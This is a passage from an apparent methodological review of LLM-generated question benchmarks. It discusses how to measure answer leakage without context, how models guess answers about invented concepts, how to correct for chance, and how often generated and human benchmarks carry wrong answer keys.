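Some responses replaced the invented name with a similar real one without saying so. For instance, when asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model described the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. In a no-context test, this answer would appear to contradict the generated passage, although the model was answering a different question.

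It is hard to say how much of this affected the contradiction figures. Jung and Gonen did not test GPT-5 or Claude. Liu and colleagues found no contradictions in items with replaced names, which suggests that GPT-5 usually declined when it didn't recognise a name. Their QASC result is harder to interpret because QASC is a multiple-choice benchmark. If the generated items kept that format, a model could pick a wrong option without believing it, and GPT-5 apparently declined none of those questions. Yet it also got 86% of the QASC items with replaced names wrong, and none of those answers counted as contradictions. The contradiction figures depend on which answers count as "confident", and Liu and colleagues give no criterion for that.

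### Which Echoes?

The Echoes example is ambiguous because at least two real groups used the name in the 1960s. One was an English band that backed Dusty Springfield, and the other was a vocal trio from Queens, New York, who had a hit in 1961 with "Baby Blue". The English band had about ten guitarists in eleven years. One of them, Vic Briggs, filled in for three weeks in 1961 while still at school and returned for part of 1965.

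Without a date, "Vic Briggs" is a defensible reply but hardly the only possible one. It doesn't really contradict the passage either, because the passage is about a different band with the same name. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024), a study of ambiguous names such as Apple, distinguishes knowing a name's possible meanings from applying the right one to a given question. The Echoes question alone doesn't indicate which band it means, but the passage should make that clear, and a competent reader would then have little reason to think of Briggs.

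A contradiction can therefore be a real conflict about one subject, an accidental match between two names, or a guess. The three-way rule counts all of these together, although the first is the most likely to mislead a model that has the passage.

### Repeated questions and outside checks

Repeated sampling, as in Simhi and colleagues' six-sample test, helps to distinguish knowledge from guessing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, sampled eight responses to each question. If $c_q$ of the responses are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade for question $q$ is

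$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

Refusals and partly correct answers are left out of the count. A model knows a fact, by their definition, if the grade exceeds one half on each of four questions about it, two in each direction. (For a band's first concert, one direction asks for the venue and the other for the band.)

Sorting a question by a single response can easily mislabel it. In an example from *When to Trust Context* (2025), a model correctly names the winner of the 1974 World Series in 6 of 32 attempts. A test with one query would label that question as leaking about 19% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 46% with three queries and 81% with eight. The model only partly knows such a fact, and a benchmark report could put it in a separate category.

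A no-context test should also use the same reasoning setting as the benchmark, or it may underestimate leakage, because models can recall some facts only when they reason before answering. Calderon and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts tested, but cannot recall 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly.

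Their method also suggests a limit that repetition can't remove. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original text up to the point where the fact appears. The model often recalled facts this way that it didn't recall from the question alone. A generated passage about a real subject might jog a model's memory in the same way. If so, withholding the context would understate how much the model relies on memory when it has the context. Nobody seems to have tested this on generated items.

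The model also needs to be allowed to say that it does not know. Jung and Gonen's results suggest first asking whether it recognises the subject, since asking this directly produced far fewer false claims. But the models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. If a model declines to state a fact it knows, a question it could answer without the context will appear to need it. It would be safer to ask every question twice, once requiring an answer to measure leakage and once allowing "I don't know" to count contradictions.

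An outside source can then show whether an invented name already belongs to something, as many do. Jung and Gonen's program assembled 109,573 candidate names, and 28% of them appeared in the Dolma corpus. Checking one corpus is not enough, because a web search later flagged 4.6% of a sample of names that had passed the Dolma check. Dolma's documents also stop in 2023.

Li, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents* that models cannot have trained on their documents, because a model wrote them about entities and events that do not exist. The documents are probably new for that reason, but the names in them still need checking.

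Together these checks would sort the contradictions. Unsupported answers that vary from sample to sample are guesses. A steady answer that a search confirms for a real namesake means the generator has reused a name. A steady answer with no support anywhere might be a repeated hallucination or a fact the search missed, and someone would have to check it.

### What the difference between two averages hides

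The last step is to match each item's result without the context to its result with the context. There are four possible combinations. Let $a$ be the share of items that a model gets right both times, $h$ the share it gets right only without the context, $b$ the share it gets right only with it, and $d$ the share it gets wrong both times. Then

$$\text{leakage} = a + h, \qquad \text{accuracy with context} = a + b, \qquad \text{answerability gain} = b - h.$$

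The gain is the share of items the model answers correctly only with the context, minus the share it answers correctly only without it, so quite different benchmarks can have the same gain. GPT-5 scored 19% on the HotpotQA-style items without context and 69% with it, which is consistent with both columns below and with anything between them.

| Without context | With context | Percentage if context spoils nothing | Percentage if context spoils all it can |
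|---|---|---|---|
| right | right ($a$) | 19 | 0 |
| right | wrong ($h$) | 0 | 19 |
| wrong | right ($b$) | 50 | 69 |
| wrong | wrong ($d$) | 31 | 12 |

The gain is 50 points either way. The first column is probably closer to the truth here, because a correct passage should rarely lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. If that happened often, it would suggest that some passages don't support their answer keys. Liu and colleagues must have had the paired answers, but they published only the averages.

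Spoiled answers, which are right without the context but wrong with it, are common when the passages come from a search system. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18% on the HotpotQA-style items with no context but only 7% with passages from a retrieval system called OG-RAG, so at least 11 of every 100 items must have gone from right to wrong. On the WikiHop-style items, its accuracy fell from 35% to 23%.

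In published paired results, adding context corrects some answers and spoils others. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer to 17% of questions and spoiled it on 10%, a net gain of seven points. The top retrieved document contained the answer for 88% of the corrected questions but only 14% of the spoiled ones, so poor search results caused many of the new errors.

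*Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 300 multiple-choice legal questions. The model answered 278 correctly from memory and 289 with retrieved passages. With retrieval, 21 wrong answers became right and 10 right answers became wrong. McNemar's test, which uses only the items that changed, gave a p-value of 0.072, so even this improvement might be due to chance.

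The same method of counting works for other additions to a model. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) compared two memory modules on 38,627 questions. The first corrected 704 answers and spoiled 381, while the second corrected 633 and spoiled 482. Most of the first module's advantage came from spoiling fewer answers, which average accuracy would not have shown.

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) turns the four shares into two rates that are easier to compare between models. The correction rate is $b/(1-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is accuracy without the context. It is the fraction of initially wrong answers that become right when the model is given the context. The preservation rate, $1 - h/p_0$, is the fraction of initially right answers that stay right. For GPT-5 on the HotpotQA-style items, the correction rate could be anywhere from 62% to 85%, and the preservation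 rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Small samples and newer models

Liu and colleagues state that they used 74 HotpotQA, 70 WikiHop and 100 QASC questions, and the same numbers of directly generated ones, but their results suggest that each generated set had 100 questions. Every direct-generation accuracy in their tables is a whole percentage, such as .190. With 74 questions, 14 correct answers would give .189 and 15 would give .203. The discrepancy hardly changes the conclusions, but it means that some generated questions have no counterpart among the originals they tested.

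With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for a contradiction rate of 70% runs from about 60% to 78%. The interval is 13% to 28% for the 19% that leaked, and 6% to 19% for the 11% that passed. Zero passes out of 100 is compatible with a true pass rate of almost 4%. The general finding that few items escaped both faults holds across these intervals, but the samples are too small to establish small differences between the three sets.

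The intervals also cover only sampling variation among items from this generator and this prompt. A different generator could do better or worse by far more than ten points. The comparison with the replaced-name items was also uneven, because those items had passed a filter that rejected any question a model could answer without context in three attempts. The directly generated items did not go through this filter, which would have removed many of the leaking ones.

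As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. A stronger generator might choose more distinctive names, but a stronger answering model would know more obscure facts, so it is unclear which way the results would change. PHANTOMBENCH gives a hint about how often newer models guess. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, the hallucination rate on invented entities fell from 38% to 14% for dates and from 40% to 28% for places, but it rose on most of the questions about invented technical terms.

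*MemoReason* (2026) is the most similar recent work. It pairs factual questions with ten fictitious variants of each and checks whether a model's answers stay correct. GPT-OSS 20B got the fictitious version wrong in 7.6% of the cases where it had the factual one right, and the reverse happened in 4.4%. All nine models lost more correct answers than they gained on the fictitious versions, and the difference was clear for seven. Reading about unfamiliar things reduced accuracy only modestly, at least when the variants kept the original question's form.

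*OenoBench* (2026), a set of questions about wine, separates 1,601 questions flagged as solvable without a source from 1,665 that depend on one. Every model scored 27 to 40 points higher on the first group. That group had a larger share of easy questions, but among the hardest questions the average gap was still 26 points, and 31 for Claude Opus 4.7.

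## Why invented questions can be answered without their context

A model can answer a question correctly without its context even when it has no fact to remember. The model almost certainly remembered the answer to the *Pan's Labyrinth* question, but models also answer questions about invented things correctly far more often than they would by blind guessing.

### Agreement about imaginary concepts

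Zhou and colleagues, who collected the question about the Zorban faith, measured this in an experiment they first posted in July 2024 and published more fully in July 2025. They had 13 models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3) write questions on 17 college subjects, from mathematics to religion.

Each model wrote four-option questions about made-up concepts, producing "direct questions" from the prompt alone and "context questions" from a textbook paragraph it had first made up. It wrote 20 of each kind per subject, and the models wrote 8,840 questions in total.

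All 13 models then answered every question in a new session, with the options shuffled. They never saw the paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the task with this question:

- Question: Which two particles are involved in the Peterson interaction?
- Options: a neutrino and a neutron; a proton and an electron; an electron and a positron; an up quark and a down quark.
- Reference answer: a neutrino and a neutron.

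The Peterson interaction does not exist, so no pair of particles is more correct than another, and random guessing would match the answer key 25% of the time. On average, the models matched the key on 54% of the direct questions and 86% of the context questions. Four models reached 96% on the context questions that GPT-3.5 wrote.

These percentages leave out refusals. If a model gives $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers to $N$ questions and refuses the rest, its correctness rate $\kappa$ and answering rate $\alpha$ are

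$$\kappa = \frac{c}{c + w}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c + w}{N}.$$

Claude 3 Opus shows why both rates matter. It answered only 44% of the direct questions and got 60% of those right, the highest correctness rate of any model. It therefore got about 26% of all the direct questions right, the lowest share of any model.

Liu and colleagues define leakage as the share of all questions answered correctly, which is the product $\kappa\alpha$. It averages about 48% for direct questions and 85% for context questions. By that measure, a benchmark made of the context questions would leak more than HotpotQA, although hardly any of the answers to the context questions could come from memory.

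Hardly any of the generated concepts appear to be real. Zhou and colleagues searched Google for them and found nothing relevant for over 90%. But the generators did not always follow the instruction to invent. One of Mistral Large's questions is about quantum tunnelling, which is a real phenomenon. Mistral Large's direct questions were also the easiest, with an average correctness rate of 66%.

### What gives the answer away

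To see how well common sense would work, three of the researchers guessed the answers to 340 of the questions and found some cues. One question describes a company with a high rate of "Flibulation", and only the correct option repeats the word. Another asks what reduces the correlations in entangled quantum systems, and only two of the four options, superposition decay and entanglement dampening, describe something getting weaker. Ruling out the other two raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. In some questions, the wrong options sounded more negative than the right one.

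The researchers still did much worse than the models. So did a simple rule based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For each question, the rule chose the option that had the lowest perplexity as a reply, as measured with an open model.

| Way of choosing | Direct questions | Context questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 25% | 25% |
| Researchers' guesses | 35% | 55% |
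| Least surprising option (four open models) | 32–34% | 49–56% |
| The 13 models' own answers | 54% | 86% |

The length of the options explains part of the difference between the two kinds of question. For most generators, the correct option was the longest of the four in more than half of the context questions, while length barely predicted the answer in the direct questions. Always choosing the longest option would therefore beat chance on context questions but fall short of 86%.

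The order of the options matters less. When Zhou and colleagues kept the options in the order the generator wrote them, correctness rose by about three points on direct questions and one on context questions. Some models gained around ten points on their own direct questions. The main experiment shuffled the options, so order cannot explain its results.

Zhou and colleagues next asked each generator for five questions in a single response. Models answered the later questions correctly more often than the earlier ones, and they also did better on longer questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that generators "warm up", meaning that their words become more predictable to other models as they write more. This would also explain why context questions, which follow a paragraph, are easier than direct ones. However, the evidence about question length is only a correlation, as they acknowledged in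 the preprint. A longer question may simply contain more clues.

They repeated the experiment with invented stories on ten themes, such as friendship or an ancient empire, and the results count against warm-up as the main cause. For direct questions, the model only imagined a story and asked about a detail. For context questions, it first wrote three to five paragraphs, which should have given it more warm-up than a single textbook paragraph. Yet the correctness rate rose only from 54% for direct questions to 58% for context questions, while for textbook concepts it rose from 54% to 86%.

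The kind of fact seems to matter more. One story question asks what message Sarah found hidden in an antique locket. The answer is a secret code, but the other options, which are map coordinates, an old photograph and an apology note, would also suit a story. A textbook concept usually has a name that fits its purpose, so a reader can often work out the purpose from the name. If this explanation is right, a benchmark writer should ask for arbitrary details such as names and dates, and avoid asking what an invented thing is for. However, even the story questions were answered correctly without their context far more often than chance would predict.

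### Models that recognise the fiction and answer anyway

A model may match the answer key without mistaking the concept for a real one. Zhou and colleagues added a fifth option, "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist." On average, models chose it for 59% of direct questions but only 28% of context questions. When asked outright whether the textbook paragraphs described real concepts, models said no for 55% of the paragraphs.

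GPT-4 Turbo changed the most. It had answered almost every direct question in the main experiment, but it chose the fifth option 90% of the time when that option was available. GPT-3.5 chose it only 9% of the time. A high answering rate can therefore mean that the model followed the instruction to pick a letter, rather than that it treated the concept as real. Similarly, Jung and Gonen's models gave locations for invented entities that they did not accept as real when asked directly.

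Adding such an option to a no-context test would reduce guessing, but it would not identify the questions that are easy to guess. A model that correctly labels a concept as nonexistent might still have picked the correct answer if it had been required to choose one.

### Why different models guess alike

Five older models, from BERT to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, scored close to chance, with 23% to 27% on direct questions and 24% to 30% on context questions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are smaller than GPT-NeoX, yet even their base versions, which were not trained to follow instructions, scored about 48% and 82%. The effect therefore doesn't require a large model or instruction training.

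Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is overlapping training data. Recent models learn from much the same web pages, code and books, on the order of 10 trillion tokens. GPT-NeoX learned from about 240 billion. Some recent models may also have trained on text that other models wrote. The invented concepts are almost never on the web, so the models must be extending similar data in similar ways.

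This is plausible, but the older models are weak evidence for it. Models of that generation also did poorly on multiple-choice exams about real subjects, so they may have scored low only because they could not handle the format.

### Answering from the options alone

Models can also guess the answers to multiple-choice questions written by people. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave models only the answer options. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Letting models reason before answering improved their options-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 25 when the question was included.

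A high score on options alone does not always mean that the options are badly written. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what belongs in a recycling bin, with four options: used motor oil, a soda can, styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model shown only the options might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might notice that the can is the only recyclable item, infer the question and answer it, which uses the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

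Their toolkit tries to separate the two. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are each given only the options, and they reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess the question. Another model compares the guessed question with the real one. The toolkit reports a shortcut if the majority answer is correct but the guessed question doesn't match. On 271 questions labelled by people, GPT-5's comparisons agreed with the human labels 82% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 84% of the time.

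Balepur and colleagues ran the toolkit on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. It found shortcuts in 4% of questions in QASC and CommonsenseQA and 23% in SocialIQA, with the other benchmarks in between. The models answered 83% of TruthfulQA questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts, because the models usually guessed the question too.

Part of the 6% and 83% figures may reflect memory. The same toolkit found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, in full or nearly so, and a model trained on a question may recall it from its options. The method also has the model choose an answer before it guesses the question. The model could pick the can because it is the only drink and think of recycling afterwards, and the toolkit would then miss the shortcut. No model has been trained on newly generated questions, so an options-only test should work better on them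 than on old benchmarks.

The toolkit also checks 19 rules that educators use when they write exam questions. Several concern giveaways, such as a correct option that is longer than the rest, repeats words from the question, or is the only one that fits it grammatically. Another giveaway is a correct option that combines parts of the others. In one example, the options are an abundance of fire, absolutely zero snow, a plethora of snow, and frogs falling from the sky. The answer is a plethora of snow, the only option that mentions both snow and a large amount. Model judges agree only moderately with people on these rules, so the rates for individual rules are rough.

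Adding wrong options written by a model does not necessarily make guessing harder. MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with extra options written by a model. By the toolkit's count, the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with options marked wrong that were actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", but a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option.

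Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a large Qwen model to repair the TruthfulQA questions, giving them a list of the rules each question broke. The share of questions that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions broke a rule that the original had not.

### Correcting for blind guesses

The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share $p$ of the questions and picks at random among $k$ options for the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = p + (1-p)/k$, and solving for $p$ gives

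$$p = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

This matters for the QASC results, since QASC's questions have eight options. The models seem to have seen these options. Liu and colleagues do not print their prompts or say so outright, but they attribute the narrow range of QASC scores to its multiple-choice format. The scores on QASC questions with replaced names are also consistent with this. Without context, the three models got 14%, 17% and 16% of these questions right, just above the 12.5% expected from random picks.

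The three-attempt filter on those questions could not rule out lucky guesses. Random guesses among eight options are wrong three times in a row with probability $(7/8)^3$, or 67%, and the next guess still has a one-in-eight chance of being correct.

The table applies the correction to all three versions of QASC, assuming the models always saw eight options. Each cell gives the accuracy without context before and after the correction.

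| Answering model | Original | Directly generated | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% → 71% | 32% → 22% | 14% → 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% → 79% | 53% → 46% | 17% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% → 74% | 38% → 29% | 16% → 4% |

The correction makes replacing names look even better. Almost all the apparent leakage in the questions with replaced names could be luck, while most of the leakage in the directly generated ones remains. But with only 100 questions, the 95% interval for GPT-5's 22% on the directly generated questions runs from about 13% to 33%, and its 2% on those with replaced names could be anything from zero to 11%. The correction also depends on the number of options. If the generator wrote only four per question, GPT-5's uncorrected 32% would become 9% instead of 22%.

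The formula corrects only for blind guessing. Applied to the correctness rates for imaginary concepts, it would imply that the models knew the answers to 39% of the direct questions and 81% of the context questions, even though the concepts do not exist. It also underestimates lucky guesses when some options are implausible. A reader who can dismiss six out of ten options has a one in four chance of guessing correctly, rather than one in ten. The corrected 22% for QASC may therefore still include informed guesses.

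### Telling recall from guesswork

The most direct control is to remove the answer options. Zhou and colleagues did this with four GPT models and had GPT-4o score the free-text answers. An answer scored 100 if it matched the correct option, 50 if it matched a wrong one, and close to zero if it was unlike any of them. The average score was 40 for direct questions and 61 for context questions.

A model could average 50 by always matching wrong options, so these scores are not accuracies. But for the average to reach 61, at least 22% of the answers must have scored above 50, which means they resembled the correct option. Some context questions can therefore be guessed even without options, probably because the name of the concept or the wording of the question suggests the answer. Removing the options makes lucky guesses rarer, but a model can still infer the answer.

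A second control is to show a model the options without the question. If accuracy stays well above chance, the options contain clues to the answer. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test, so it is unclear how much of their 86% depended on the options alone. The test would take one extra query per question, and the writer could then replace the options that models pick too easily.

Shuffling the options is also easy, and it removes any pattern in where the generator puts the correct answer. In the imaginary-concept experiment, shuffling made a difference of only a few points.

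Testing questions with a model from another family removes only the small advantage that models have on their own questions, and leaves any guessing habits that the families share. Averaged over Zhou and colleagues' published grid of results, models scored 57% on their own direct questions and 53% on those written by models from other families. For context questions, the figures were 87% and 86%.

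None of the 13 models is newer than mid-2024 or was trained to reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as candidates for a follow-up. Asking the GPT models to think step by step made little difference in their experiment, but the 2025 results from showing models only the answer options suggest that reasoning now helps somewhat.

Most of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, whereas many context tests ask for a name or a short phrase. Nobody could guess "Alex Chen" from a question about the Echoes' lead guitarist, but a nationality or a yes-or-no answer is much easier. In the HotpotQA and WikiHop questions with replaced names, where recall should be nearly impossible, Liu and colleagues' three models still got between 1% and 14% right without the context. Those figures roughly show how much guessing contributes when there are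 no options to choose from.

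## Wrong answer keys: how often they occur and how well models catch them

Withholding the context and correcting for guesses both rely on a correct answer key. But the model that generates the questions also writes the key, and it may write a wrong answer or a question that has no correct answer. People can find these errors by reading the items, but that is slow, so researchers often use another model instead.

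### What can be wrong with an item

The table shows five common faults. The examples of a false key, a missing option and a missing equation come from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025), which classified the errors in the MMLU exam benchmark. The question about Lily is a sample item from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), and the Peterson interaction is from the experiment on imaginary concepts.

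| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The key is false | A question asks what to call a virus that, like influenza, emerges suddenly and spreads worldwide. "Pandemic" is an option, but the key gives another. |
| No option is correct | A question asks who won the Champions League in 2020–21, but Chelsea, the winner, is not an option. |
| Several options are correct | A question asks how Lily will respond when her brother wins an award that he partly owes to her. In all four options she praises him and says that she feels overlooked. |
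| The premise is false | A question asks which two particles are involved in the Peterson interaction, which does not exist. |
| The wording depends on something unseen | A question begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16" but includes no equation. |

The last fault is common when a model writes questions about a passage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?*, found that a simple prompt often produced questions that referred to the passage or assumed that the reader knew its subject. They therefore told the model to name everything it asked about and to avoid phrases such as "according to the text". Such a phrase does little harm if the answering model receives the same passage. In a RAG test, however, the search program receives only the question, and a phrase like "the game" doesn't identify which passage to retrieve.

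Some items can be answered even though material they refer to is missing. Another of Yuan and colleagues' sample items mentions an "accompanying diagram" of an apartment building that isn't provided. The task is to find the probability that a balcony is larger than 8 square metres, where each balcony's area is the integral of $3x^2 + 2x + 1$ from 0 to 2. That integral is 14, so every balcony is large enough and the probability is 1, which matches the answer key.

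Grading errors can look like faulty items. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts distinguished between model errors, benchmark errors and correct answers that an automatic grader had rejected. Such grading errors can be very common. When researchers at the Stanford AI Lab reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found about 30 invalid results. Roughly 28 were grading errors, one was an ambiguous question and one was a wrong key.

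### How BenchMaker scores correctness

Yuan and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of correctness in directly generated items. Their system, BenchMaker, writes multiple-choice questions from a short description of the ability to be tested. To see how much its checks help, they also had GPT-4o mini write questions from a single prompt without checks. They used 21 descriptions based on the human-made benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag (everyday situations). The model wrote 500 questions for each.

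On a scale where the human-made benchmarks score 1 for correctness, the unchecked questions scored 0.665 on mathematics, 0.894 on MMLU-Pro-style questions and 0.862 on HellaSwag-style ones.

These scores come from a model judge, Qwen-Plus. Yuan and colleagues chose a judge from a different company than the generator because models tend to favour their own output. The judge is instructed to check the given solution step by step instead of solving the problem itself. It gives 1 if it judges both the reasoning and the answer correct, 0.5 if the reasoning has mistakes but the answer is right, and 0 if the answer is wrong.

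Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on questions from MATH, which they assumed were all correct, so a perfect judge would have scored every question 1. Qwen-Plus gave harder and longer questions lower scores and wrote longer analyses of them. Once the researchers controlled for the length of the analysis, difficulty and question length no longer had a significant effect on its scores. They concluded that a longer analysis gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

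They corrected for this with a regression:

$$f(i) = \beta_i + \beta_{\text{len}} \cdot \text{judge length} + \epsilon.$$

Here $f(i)$ is the judge's average score for benchmark $i$, and $\beta_{\text{len}}$ is the effect of a longer analysis. The corrected score, $\beta_i$, estimates how the benchmarks would compare if the judge wrote equally long analyses of all of them.

The correction treats the whole effect of length as a mistake by the judge, which is reasonable for MATH questions if they are all correct. But a judge may also write more because it is explaining a real fault, and then the correction hides part of that fault.

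The scores are also relative to the human benchmarks, which are set to 1. A score of 0.665 does not mean that 66.5% of the keys are correct, because the judge gives half marks and the human benchmark has errors of its own. If 95% of the human keys were correct and the scores were exactly proportional to correctness, 0.665 would correspond to about 63%. Scores can also exceed 1. The full BenchMaker system reached 1.020 on MMLU-Pro-style questions, so the judge rated them above a human benchmark in which Balepur and colleagues' toolkit found many faulty options.

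### Two ways to repair a key

BenchMaker corrects its items in two ways. In one, stepwise self-correction, the model writes the question, the reasoning, the options and the answer key in that order, and checks each part before it writes the next. If it finds an error, it starts over.

Yuan and colleagues had first tried having the model check and revise each finished item, which helped slightly in mathematics but hardly at all on MMLU-Pro-style questions. One likely reason is that a model can redo a calculation, but if it treats a false claim as true, it will probably approve that claim again. In the 2023 consistency test, GPT-4 agreed with its own trivia answers 95% of the time.

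The second method compares conflicting answers:

1. The generator answers its own question several times, as if it were taking the test.
2. The system compares the most common answer with the key.
3. If they match, the key stays.
4. If they differ, the generator compares the reasoning behind each answer and chooses one. The chosen answer becomes the key.

The last step relies on earlier evidence that models judge two solutions side by side more accurately than one alone.

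The table shows the results for mathematics as the researchers added one feature after another. The last column is the average error rate of 12 models on the hardest fifth of the questions.

| Version | Correctness score | Errors on hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written MATH questions | 1.000 | 75.2% |
| Single prompt | 0.665 | 63.5% |
| With more varied wording | 0.623 | 62.8% |
| With stepwise self-correction | 0.924 | 55.7% |
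| With comparison of conflicting answers | 1.019 | 51.5% |
| With hard questions as examples | 0.994 | 68.3% |
| With strategies for writing hard questions (full system) | 0.930 | 76.8% |

Stepwise self-correction brought most of the improvement, but the two features that make questions harder then undid part of it. BenchMaker measures difficulty by how often the generator's answers disagree with the key, and it uses the most difficult items as examples for new ones. Frequent disagreement can also mean that the key is wrong, so BenchMaker may sometimes base new items on faulty ones.

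The full system is still cheap at about half a cent per mathematics question, compared with a fifth of a cent for the single prompt. It takes 25 seconds per question, compared with 10.

### Why better keys made the questions look easier

As the keys improved, the error rate on the hardest questions fell from 62.8% to 51.5%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong keys had made the questions seem harder than they were, because a model that answers correctly loses the mark if the key is wrong. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions, but 20 of the keys are wrong. If the wrong keys are spread evenly, the model loses about 12 marks it deserved. It might gain two by matching wrong keys, so its score drops to about 50.

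The same effect appears in image benchmarks. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

Self-correction could also have lowered the error rate by removing hard questions, since the generator starts again when it detects a mistake and probably makes more mistakes on hard questions. This is less likely to explain the second drop, from 55.7% to 51.5%, because comparing answers usually changes only the key. However, the new key is the answer the generator gives most often. If that answer is a common mistake, other models will tend to give it too, and their scores will rise even though the key is still wrong.

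### Eighty items checked by hand

Yuan and colleagues also checked 80 randomly chosen BenchMaker items themselves. Three had the wrong key and three had no correct option, so 7.5% were faulty. The 95% confidence interval is about 3.5% to 15%.

The judge flagged five of the same 80 items, and three of those were among the six that people had found.

| | Faulty according to people | Sound according to people |
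|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 3 | 2 |
| Passed by the judge | 3 | 72 |

Three of the judge's five flags were right, a precision of 60%. It found three of the six faulty items, a recall of 50%. Both figures are very uncertain, with intervals of 23% to 88% for precision and 19% to 81% for recall.

The judge agreed with people on 75 of the 80 items, or 94%, but a judge that passed every item would have agreed on 74. When most items are sound, overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge catches the bad ones.

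The judge estimated the overall error rate better than it identified the faulty items. It flagged 6.3% of items, close to the 7.5% that people found faulty, because its two false alarms nearly offset the three faults it missed. A researcher might therefore use such a judge to compare two generators, but removing only the flagged items would have left half of the faulty ones in the benchmark.

All 80 items came from the full system. The single-prompt questions had no comparable check, so nobody knows what percentage of wrong keys a score of 0.665 corresponds to.

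### Sixteen out of sixteen

Better prompts can also reduce faulty items, but small trials may exaggerate the improvement. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce two reading tests with GPT-4 Turbo. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. The model received the original Wikipedia passages, so this was grounded generation.

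Gill and colleagues counted a question as valid if it followed the guidelines of the original benchmark. This is stricter than requiring a correct key, because a question with a correct answer still fails if, for example, it is not about the negation. One of the researchers judged 16 questions from each promising prompt.

The original instructions for human writers worked poorly, so the researchers wrote their own. Their first prompts produced valid questions in 6 of 16 attempts (37.5%) for CondaQA and 4 of 16 (25%) for DROP. They then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each a separate call to a model. For DROP, one filter rejected questions that needed outside knowledge, such as the rules of a sport.

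Of the 114 questions sampled from the final CondaQA prompt, 72.8% were valid. All 16 questions from the final DROP prompt were valid in the small trial, but only 88.7% were valid in a larger sample of about 100.

This drop is not surprising. If a prompt fails with probability $f$, it gives 16 valid questions in a row with probability $(1-f)^{16}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17.$$

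A prompt that produces 16 valid questions out of 16 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. At the larger sample's failure rate of 11.3%, a prompt would produce 16 valid questions in a row about 15% of the time. The researchers had also tried several prompts and continued with the best one, which makes a lucky result more likely. Showing with the same confidence that a prompt fails less than 5% of the time would require 59 valid questions in a row.

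The result also depends on who judges the questions. Gill and colleagues asked 16 outside language-processing researchers to assess some of the questions that a team member had already judged. The outside researchers accepted 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions, while the team member had accepted 77.4%, and both accepted only 48%. For DROP questions to which the model had added a reasoning step, the outside researchers accepted more than the team member did, 78% compared with 53%.

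The generated questions were also easier. For this comparison, Gill and colleagues kept only valid questions for which at least two of three people gave the same answer. Five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the originals, and up to 14 points higher on the CondaQA ones. These gaps may overstate how much easier the generated questions were. The originals apparently did not have to pass the same agreement test, so wrong or ambiguous keys may have lowered the models' scores on them. The outside researchers considered only 78% of the original DROP questions and 58% of the original CondaQA questions valid.

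Human answers cost much more than a model's. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers, or about $1.40 each.

### Human benchmarks have wrong keys too

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.5% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. The rate reaches 57% in virology, where many simple questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, perhaps because a program misread the source. In college chemistry, a program sometimes split long questions and made the end of the question the first answer option.

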